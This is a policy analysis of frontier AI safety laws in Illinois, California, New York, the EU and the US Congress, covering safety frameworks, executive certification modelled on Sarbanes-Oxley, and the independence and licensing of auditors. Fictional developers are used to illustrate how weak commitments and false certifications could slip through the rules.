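A promise that is easy to check can still be a poor safeguard. Suppose Annex B puts 40 people in each group, 20% of people succeed with the search engine, and the model raises the success rate to 35%. The real gap is 15 points, well over the 10-point threshold. But about one time in four, the measured gap would fall below 10 points by chance, and Corvane would release the model without further safeguards. With 160 people in each group, this would happen about one time in seven. A compliance auditor would pass Corvane with either group size, because deciding whether the trial is big enough is a judgement of adequacy, which a compliance audit doesn't cover.

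### The yearly review and the 30-day rule

A large developer in Illinois must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The Act doesn't specify what the review must consider or require a written record of it, so a company could read its framework quickly and leave it unchanged. SB 1047 was a little stricter, because the review had to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice. Corvane could make its review auditable by keeping a dated note of the test results, incidents and outside research that its staff considered.

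A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. National Law Review summarizes California's identical rule as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which overstates the rule. The 30 days start when the company changes its framework, not when its models suddenly become more capable.

The rule also lets a company explain a change after acting on it. Corvane could relax its biology threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 3 June, and publish the change on 1 July. The Act doesn't settle which version of the framework would have applied on 3 June, and so whether the release complied. The 30-day allowance suggests that a change can take effect before it is published, though one could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. Legislators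 could remove the doubt by providing that no change takes effect until the company has published it.

Illinois also does not define a material modification. The FRONTIER Act would define it as a significant change to the framework, including a significant change in how the company assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. It would also have the Under Secretary write detailed criteria. Without something similar, a developer could treat the removal of one test as a minor edit and publish no justification.

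### Reports at each release and every three months

The framework describes what a company generally does, and the transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer in Illinois must publish one when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

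Unlike California, Illinois requires large developers to provide these summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois Act does not prescribe common fields, however, so the files may be hard to compare. If companies used comparable fields, a researcher could check several years of releases and see which tests no longer appeared.

A new version of an existing model needs a report only if the developer has substantially modified it. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides this, so it has a good deal of control over how often it must report. The FRONTIER Act would remove some of this control by giving examples of substantial modifications, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, and by requiring the Under Secretary to write criteria. The bill would also let a developer postpone publishing its report when it releases a model confidentially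 for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the release.

A model used only inside the company does not require a transparency report, but large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. A developer that did no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. Corvane could prevent this by committing, in the internal-use part of its framework, to do one every quarter. The FRONTIER Act has a similar three-month rule, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule.

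### The European code of practice

The European Union asks companies for much more. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Like the US laws, the chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it also covers harmful manipulation of people. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

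The AI Act's duties apply even to companies that do not sign the code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four duties that the chapter puts into practice: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. CSET also writes that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, but the code's opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

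A signatory must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. Besides a general description of how it assesses and reduces risk, the framework has to contain:

- the trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which the company runs quick evaluations during development;
- risk tiers, with criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and reasons for those criteria;
- the mitigations the company would need at each tier;
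- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead;
- who is responsible for each part of the work, and how the company updates the framework.

The US state laws do not require the forecast. The forecast warns regulators about dangerous models before they exist, and readers can later compare it with what happened. The signatory must settle the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

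The signatory must then assess its framework every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if it has good grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it. A serious incident with a similar model elsewhere could be enough. The company must judge whether the framework suits the risks of its models, now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It must also list every instance in which it did not follow the framework, explain why, and plan remedies where further breaches could occur. Each update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, which would spare an auditor the kind of doubt that arose over Corvane's June release. The European version leaves the judgement of adequacy to the company itself, while Illinois does not require one from anyone.

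Before releasing a model, the company identifies its risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It documents this process in a model report to the EU's AI Office, where it must explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A US transparency report summarizes for the public what the company did, whereas the European report requires the company to justify its decision to a regulator.

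Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip this step if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal while few qualified evaluators exist. The rule is still firmer than the Illinois one, which only requires a company to describe how it approaches outside assessment.

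The duties began a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How much it uses these powers will depend partly on its staff. In 2025 the drafting experts called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for much better pay to attract specialists.

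### Passing by promising less

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million the first time the developer fails to comply with its own framework, but the state has no penalty for a framework that covers all ten subjects and commits the developer to very little.

Corvane promises outside testing before every release but skips it once because of a tight schedule. Tresk, a fictional competitor, promises only to consider outside testing and never arranges any. Corvane's auditor reports a material deviation, while Tresk's reports substantial compliance. Corvane's lawyers would sensibly recommend deleting the promise at the next review. Corvane would have to publish a justification, but it could say it was following industry practice and cite Tresk as an example.

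The audit strengthens this temptation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California holds companies to their commitments without any systematic way of checking them. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so a company might break an ambitious promise unnoticed. In Illinois an auditor will look for breaches every year, which makes an ambitious promise riskier for the company.

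The audits have not begun, so nobody can yet observe whether companies will respond this way. The AI Downside offers some evidence that competition already affects what they promise. It reports that OpenAI added a clause allowing it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. It also describes the frameworks as voluntary pledges that each company grades and can revise for itself. That description is out of date for companies under SB 53, which must comply with their published frameworks but can still revise them. However, the three leading companies published thresholds before any law required them to. They evidently saw some benefit in making commitments, perhaps to reassure customers and governments, and that benefit still exists.

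SB 1047's drafting rule would address vague promises. Tresk, for example, could no longer write that it would "consider" outside testing without saying when and how. The proposed New York bill would require an outside verifier to point out unclear passages, which would at least embarrass the company. Under either measure, a company could still write a precise plan that commits it to very little.

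Under other proposals, the developer would not be the one to judge whether its framework is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, favors the FRONTIER Act because licensed IVOs would assess whether a very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by an employee of Fathom, the organization that developed the IVO model, supported the same idea in an earlier draft of the bill. The article objects that the state laws leave companies "grading their own homework". It calls for an independent equivalent of a crash test, with government bodies and outside experts setting the acceptable level of risk. The FRONTIER Act defines that level broadly, requiring safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to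 outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about whether the same model meets that standard. For developers below the bill's top tier, the federal minimum requirements would be the only check on a weak framework.

It is difficult to decide how much detail to demand in safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, counts this among the early decisions that will shape California's oversight for years. The report warns that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies are trusted to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government can verify what they claim. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use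 summaries under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

That approach fails when a framework is vague, because there are no claims to verify. But if a statute prescribed particular tests, models might outgrow them within a year. It would be better to require specific commitments and let each company choose and update its tests, as SB 1047's drafting rule would have done. Illinois could add such a rule in one sentence. It would also need a minimum set by someone other than the developer, to stop companies from choosing very easy tests. The FRONTIER Act's regulations could supply that minimum if the Under Secretary wrote them as standards.

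## Signing the annual certification

A framework records what a company intends to do, and a certification adds one person's signed statement that the company did it. If the statement turns out to be false, investigators know who signed it and when, and they have a specific claim to compare with the company's records.

Much of the benefit of certification comes before anyone signs. A chief executive who is accountable for the claim that outsiders tested every model before release has a reason to ask for the test reports. Executives of large companies often have their managers sign similar statements first, so the questions reach the people who know the answers.

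Signing the certification does not strengthen a weak framework. Tresk, for example, promises only to consider outside testing, so it could truthfully certify full compliance every year.

### Choosing the signatory and the words

A law can require both the chief executive and the head of safety to sign the certification, so that neither can leave a problem to the other. The chief executive has the authority to delay a release but may not understand the tests, and the head of safety, who does understand them, may not have that authority.

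The wording matters at least as much. Suppose Corvane's framework promises an outside security test every month, but the company arranged only 11 last year.

| What the chief executive states | Is it true? |
| --- | --- |
| "Corvane complied with its framework." | No |
| "Corvane materially complied with its framework." | Arguable; it depends on how much the missing test mattered |
| "Corvane made reasonable efforts to comply." | Probably, if staff tried to arrange the twelfth test |
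| "To my knowledge, Corvane complied." | Yes, if nobody told her about the gap |

The last version rewards an executive for not asking questions, unless the law also requires her to investigate. A "reasonable efforts" standard suits results that a company cannot guarantee, such as keeping out a foreign intelligence service, but it is too lenient for a monthly test, which Corvane can simply schedule.

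A certification must state the period it covers. A statement signed on 15 April that a developer "is in compliance" doesn't show whether it complied the previous June. The signatory should keep the records she relied on, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether she checked. The law must also specify whether a false statement is a crime or a civil violation, and whether the signatory or the company is liable.

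### How SB 1047's certification changed

California's legislators changed their minds about criminal liability twice in about six months. The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required two main kinds of certification. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability. If it could, it was exempt from most of the bill's duties but had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to certify each year that they had complied with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign this certification, but not under penalty of perjury.

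| Version of SB 1047 | Yearly statement | Under penalty of perjury? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced, 7 February 2024 | Certification to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division | No |
| Amended, 16 April | Same | Yes |
| Amended, 5 June | Same | Yes |
| Committee proposal, 18 June | Same, with an account of how the signatory checked | Yes |
| Final bill, August | "Statement of compliance" to the Attorney General | No |

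By mid-April, the California Legislature had extended the perjury clause to the yearly certification and softened the rule on predictions. A developer that wrongly exempted its model in good faith would count as complying with that part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. In the June version, the Legislature kept the perjury clause but lowered the confidence a developer needed for an exemption to "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty.

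The business lobby objected most strongly to certification before training. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's publication, listed it among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties". The Chamber also described a catch-22, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted in its analysis of the bill: a developer had to decide about the exemption before training a model, but had to train the model to find out whether it was dangerous. The committee agreed that this was confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption, which would have left officers certifying mainly what their companies had already done.

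The committee kept the penalty of perjury for the yearly certification and for a second one, due within 30 days of a model's first release. It also proposed that the signing officer describe how they had verified compliance, including what they had read, what testing supported the certification and which outsiders they had relied on.

Some critics went much further than the Chamber. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. That misdescribed the law, because perjury in California requires a person to willfully state something they know to be false. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that neither are wrong predictions about a model's performance.

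Brookings gives arguments for and against the perjury clause. Deliberately lying about safeguards against mass casualties might deserve a criminal penalty, and the threat of one emphasizes the need for truth even if prosecutors seldom act on it. But some people feared that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

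On 15 August, amendments made after discussions with industry replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Brookings thinks the change might have made little difference because convictions are so rare. It may have mattered more than that, because a company can treat a civil penalty as a business expense, while an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat of prison could also have led honest executives to refuse to sign statements that involved judgement, and the yearly certification involved a good deal of it.

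The California Legislature's final bill would still have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use. It kept the committee's requirement that the officer explain how they had checked compliance. The officer would also have had to include an assessment of what critical harms the model could reasonably cause, and of the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them even if staff followed it.

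The officer would also have had to state that the company had complied with the bill's safety duties, several of which required "reasonable care". What counts as reasonable care is so open to dispute that it is a poor standard to make anyone swear to. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no officer ever signed a certification under it.

### What Illinois uses instead

Large developers in Illinois will file a signed-looking document every year, but it has almost nothing to do with safety. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. The statement must contain:

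- the company's name and any other names it trades under;
- its main address and the address of each office in Illinois;
- its significant owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers the state's inquiries about the Act.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so one with widely spread shares might list nobody. Companies must renew the statement every year, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information materially changes. The state can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

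This filing helps the state work out whom to contact and bill, since the developers share the cost of running the Act. The Act lets the state's emergency management agency prescribe the form and says the statement must contain all the information the agency requires. The agency could try to make the filing more useful by adding a question about compliance, but a developer could object that the rest of the section covers only identity, ownership and contacts. Legislators could settle the matter with a short amendment.

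Illinois relies on its ban on materially false or misleading statements about safety. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. It also covers what large developers say about following their frameworks.

The exception covers only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. If Corvane's chief executive announced that the company had run all 12 security tests, sincerely believing it but without asking anyone, she would not have committed perjury under California's definition. Corvane could still have broken the Illinois ban, because making the claim without checking was hardly reasonable. In this respect the Illinois rule is stricter than the clause that caused so much alarm in California, but its consequences are milder, with civil penalties for the company rather than criminal charges against a person.

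The ban also lets a company say very little. When they release a model, large developers must describe the steps they took under their frameworks, and those descriptions can be false or misleading. But no one has to state that the company kept every promise during the year, including promises about models it never released.

Only the lead auditor must certify anything about safety, by signing the audit report to certify "the results of the audit". The auditor vouches for the audit firm's findings and has no power to make the developer change its behavior. The Act's ban on false statements covers developers and does not mention auditors, and its civil penalties likewise apply to large developers. SB 1047 would have prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports. Illinois would have to rely on other law, such as fraud law, to punish an auditor who did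 so.

### Officer certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-studied officer certification comes from finance. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with publicly traded shares must sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report. Each of them certifies that:

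- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement or misleading omission;
- the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud by people with an important role in the controls.

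Internal controls are routines that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring one employee to request a payment and another to approve it. They address the problem with certifying only "to my knowledge". An officer can claim not to have known about a particular false entry, but it is harder to claim not to have known that the company had no system for finding false entries.

Section 404 also requires a yearly report in which management assesses whether the controls over financial reporting work. Management cannot call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that a serious error would not be prevented or caught, even if no error has occurred. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have exempted many smaller and newly listed companies from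 the auditor requirement.

Section 906 makes false certification a crime. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years.

The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in it. Prosecutors could show that Scrushy had signed the certification, but they also had to prove that he knew it was false. He argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

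Studies of investors' reactions give mixed evidence about the value of officers' signatures. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices barely responded. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) studied the 42 banking groups under the same order and found that their shares rose when the executives certified. One explanation is that outsiders find a bank's loans especially hard to value, so they learn more from an executive's personal assurance. Frontier developers are also hard for outsiders to assess, which makes the banking result somewhat encouraging.

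There is more evidence about internal-control reports. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that companies exempt from the auditor's check on controls had generally corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than non-exempt companies. Exempt companies are smaller and differ in other ways, so the check may explain only part of the gap. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared more similar companies, those just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the costs reduced the market value of small companies on balance.

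An SEC survey published in 2009 found that companies that needed the auditor's opinion spent an average of about $2.9 million a year on section 404 before regulators simplified the rules in 2007, and about $2.3 million afterwards. That $2.3 million is less than half a percent of $500 million, the revenue above which Illinois requires an audit. Controls on model releases might cost more or less than controls on payments, but companies of this size could probably afford them.

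An AI developer could certify its controls in much the same way. Suppose Corvane's software blocks a release until the safety committee's approval is on file, but any senior engineer can override the block. Nobody has done so yet, and Corvane has kept its promises. A report on controls would still have to include this flaw, which a statement about compliance would leave out.

### New York's cybersecurity certification

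New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, runs a scheme closer to what an AI law would need. Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the department must protect their computer systems and, under section 500.17 of its cybersecurity regulation, submit a yearly filing about whether they did.

At first a company could only certify that it complied. One with a known gap had no form on which to admit it, so it could file a false certification or file nothing. An amendment that took effect in November 2023 created a second option. By 15 April each year, a company must now submit one of two documents about the previous calendar year:

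- a certification that it materially complied, based on enough data and documents to demonstrate this;
- an acknowledgment that it did not materially comply, which identifies every section it failed to meet, describes the nature and extent of each failure, and gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that the company already has.

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign. The company keeps the supporting records for five years, including records of anything that needed material improvement and what the company did about it.

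The department has penalized several companies for false certifications under the older form:

| Company | Years falsely certified | Settlement | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Securities Corporation, a brokerage that also sold insurance | 2019 | 2021 | $3 million |
| First Unum and Paul Revere, two related life insurers | 2018 | 2021 | $1.8 million |
| Carnival, a cruise company licensed to sell insurance | 2018 to 2020 | 2022 | $5 million |

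In all three cases, the department found that the company had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password. The penalties covered the security failings as well as the certifications, so they don't show the penalty for a false certification alone. The regulation required multi-factor authentication or an approved equivalent, which was precise enough for the department to check.

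The acknowledgment lets a company report a violation honestly, but the company has then admitted the violation in writing, and the regulation gives it no immunity. Some executives will be tempted to decide that a failure was not material, a word the regulation does not define for this purpose. An AI law could reduce the temptation by treating a prompt and complete acknowledgment as a reason for a smaller penalty and by setting a much larger penalty for concealment.

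### A certification with one missed commitment

Pellam, the fictional developer whose framework duty began in January 2029, promised in its framework to hire an outside firm every quarter to test the security of its unreleased model weights. The firm withdrew in July, and Pellam missed the third-quarter test because it had not hired a replacement. A new firm carried out the next test on 12 November and found that a former contractor's account had been able to read the weights since 20 July.

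Illinois would not require Pellam's chief executive, Dana Whitlock, to certify anything. If the state adopted New York's approach, the chief executive and the head of security might sign this in early 2030:

> We acknowledge that Pellam did not materially comply with section 7 of its frontier AI framework between 1 January and 31 December 2029. Section 7 requires an outside test of weight security every quarter. Pellam held no test in the third quarter, because the testing firm withdrew and we did not replace it. The test on 12 November found that a former contractor's account had been able to read unreleased weights since 20 July. We closed the account that day. Our logs show no use of it from 13 September onward. We had deleted the earlier logs, so we cannot rule out earlier use. We now keep access logs for a year and have signed a testing contract for all of 2030. Pellam materially complied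 with every other section. We base this statement on the three test reports, the surviving logs and signed statements from the heads of each department, which Pellam will keep for five years.

Pellam's lawyers might prefer a shorter version: "Pellam commissioned outside security tests during 2029 and promptly corrected the problems they found." This is true, but a reader would assume that the tests took place on schedule and would not suspect that the weights had been exposed for 115 days. The Illinois ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, and Whitlock could hardly call the omission reasonable if she had read the November report.

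The dates are the most important part of the disclosure because they show that a test in August or September could have found the account within weeks. The sentence about deleted logs is the most uncomfortable, because Pellam has no record of who, if anyone, used the account in the first 55 days. Without that sentence, "our logs show no use" would suggest that nobody had taken the weights, which Pellam does not know. The signatories can leave out the account's name and how it reached the files, since those details could help a thief and would not change the reader's conclusions.

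An honest signatory would choose the acknowledgment here, because the missed test left a serious weakness in place. The pair could reasonably argue that missing one test out of four was not material if the November test had found nothing. If Pellam had held the test five days late and found no problem, they could certify material compliance and mention the delay in a sentence.

Whitlock might also have signed a false certification without lying, if the head of security had assured her that all four tests took place. Whether she acted reasonably would then depend on what she had checked. There should have been four test reports, and if she had asked to see them, she would have found that one was missing. SB 1047's requirement to list the materials the officer reviewed would have made it easy to find out afterwards what she had checked.

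The same bill would have required her to assess whether the framework was adequate, even if the company followed it. A truthful answer would have been awkward for Pellam, because an account left open the day after a quarterly test could go unnoticed for three months without the company breaking any promise.

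## Choosing the auditor

An outside auditor would probably have found that Pellam was missing a test report, if its staff knew what to ask for and could risk annoying the company. Whether a developer gets such an auditor depends on who selects the auditor, who pays it, who vouches for its competence, and what it is liable for if its work is bad.

| Measure | Who selects | Who pays | Who vouches for competence | What a bad auditor risks |
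| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | No outside body | Action under general law, such as fraud law |
| New York bill | Developer, from an accredited list after 2028 | Developer | The state, from 2029 | Loss of accreditation; general law |
| California (no duty to hire an auditor) | Developer | Developer | The state, for IVOs only | Loss of IVO status or removal from the register; general law |
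| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | No outside body | General law |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, under rules not yet written | The Under Secretary | Loss of license; lawsuits only for willful misconduct |

### Selection and payment

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the signed text of SB 315, the developer chooses its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. Corvane therefore can't hire a firm it partly owns or promise a bonus for a clean report.

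The ban on result-based pay covers the current fee but not the next contract, so Corvane can pay a critical auditor in full and hire a different one the next year. An auditor with five clients of equal size would then lose a fifth of its income. It is unclear whether "financial interest" means only shares and loans or also includes a contract to sell the developer other services.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has stricter rules for the auditors of public companies' accounts. Independent directors hire the auditor, so executives don't choose who checks their work. The auditor can't keep the client's books or design its financial systems, and the partner in charge must be replaced after five years. Legislators could apply all these rules to AI audits with little change.

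They could also stop developers from paying their auditors directly. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), proposes government money or "pooled funding" so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. For example, developers might pay into a fund and a regulator would assign the auditors, much as researchers arranged in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. None of the measures in the table does this. The regulator would need to know the auditors well, or it might assign a firm that lacks the right experts.

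Auditors can lose their independence by befriending the people they audit, even when no money is involved. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calling this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, likewise said that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticize people who have become friends. But he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Rotating the audit team's members would limit these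 friendships without reducing access.

### Accreditation in New York

New York's *S. 10373* (2026), the Senate version of the bill to add yearly verification to the RAISE Act, would let developers choose any verifier through 2028, provided neither has a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, they could hire only verifiers accredited by the state office that administers the Act.

The office would have to write its accreditation rules by 1 July 2028. A verifier would need experts in corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and would have to show that it can manage conflicts of interest. The office would set out when it can revoke accreditation. It could forbid a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after leaving the verifier.

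Unlike requiring accreditation from the start, this order would let firms gain experience before the rules were final and let the office consider their early reports when deciding whom to accredit.

The bill has a drafting gap, however, because its ban on financial stakes is in the clause about the period before 2029. After that, the definition of a verifier would still exclude the developer's affiliates, and the verifier's pay still could not depend on the result. But unless the office wrote its own rule, a developer could apparently hire an accredited verifier in which it held a minority stake.

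### California's two laws

SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal separately with expertise and conduct. SB 813 tells California's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether a candidate can:

- assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods;
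- provide staff with enough technical expertise;
- manage conflicts of interest;
- stay independent of the company it assesses, including in its operations and management.

An IVO may charge the company reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, and these must take account of problems such as poor records, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

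An earlier version of the bill would have had a seven-member commission set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law relies instead on the agency and on working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know the systems best, but they will help write the criteria for the people who assess their employers.

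The agency must open AB 1405's register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, when the ban on unregistered auditors begins. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, certifications, operating procedure and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The law does not require the agency to test whether the auditor is competent, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

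The law's rules on conduct are more demanding. In the final text at CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not:

- audit a client with which it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed or an assessment it carried out for the client;
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
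- stop its employees from reporting its misconduct to the authorities, or retaliate if they do.

California's AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the client during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm can't do a client's next audit if someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the client has a reason to be agreeable, so California should have kept the waiting period.

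Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's independence rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. It can remove other auditors from the register after giving them notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

An auditor working for Corvane under the Illinois Act might have to register in California. AB 1405's register covers audits of internal controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and California law already requires Corvane to follow its framework. But under another clause, AB 1405 does not affect audits required by a statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". The Illinois audits begin a year before the register is due, so an auditor could argue that this clause exempts those audits.

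Neither California law will help much with the first Illinois audits, because the IVO procedures are due the day the Illinois audit duty starts and the register can open a year later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are "the first step in what will ultimately be a more complex ecosystem" with more required or expected audits.

### Virginia and the risk of several licenses

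The commission that studies IVOs under Virginia's HB 797 has to recommend a law for licensing them through an existing or new state agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. It also thinks the government technology industry around Washington could make Virginia a good place to start an IVO.

If several states license auditors separately, the same firm may need several approvals to audit one developer. TechNet, an industry group, raised a similar objection to SB 813, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. States could avoid most of the duplication by recognizing each other's licenses. SB 813 partly addresses the problem by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

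### The federal license

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the most detailed licensing scheme, but it applies only to IVOs. A compliance auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but would not need an official's approval. A firm that had just hired its first such expert might not qualify.

An organization applying for an IVO license would submit a plan that covers:

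- the tests, measurements and methods it will use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
- how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors it intends to use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The applicant would also have to show that it is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", which is a broader test than independence from one client. An IVO with no connection to Corvane might fail this test because of a large consulting contract with Tresk.

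If the Under Secretary applied this test literally, no IVO could pass, because all of its assessment fees would come from AI developers. The regulations would have to define independence more precisely and require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts. King expects the new IVOs to attract former engineers from major AI companies. Many probably still own shares in their former employers, so the regulations should specify whether they must sell those shares.

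The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding any of the following:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- its methods have become obsolete;
- it has broken its other duties under the bill;
- a model it verified does not achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.

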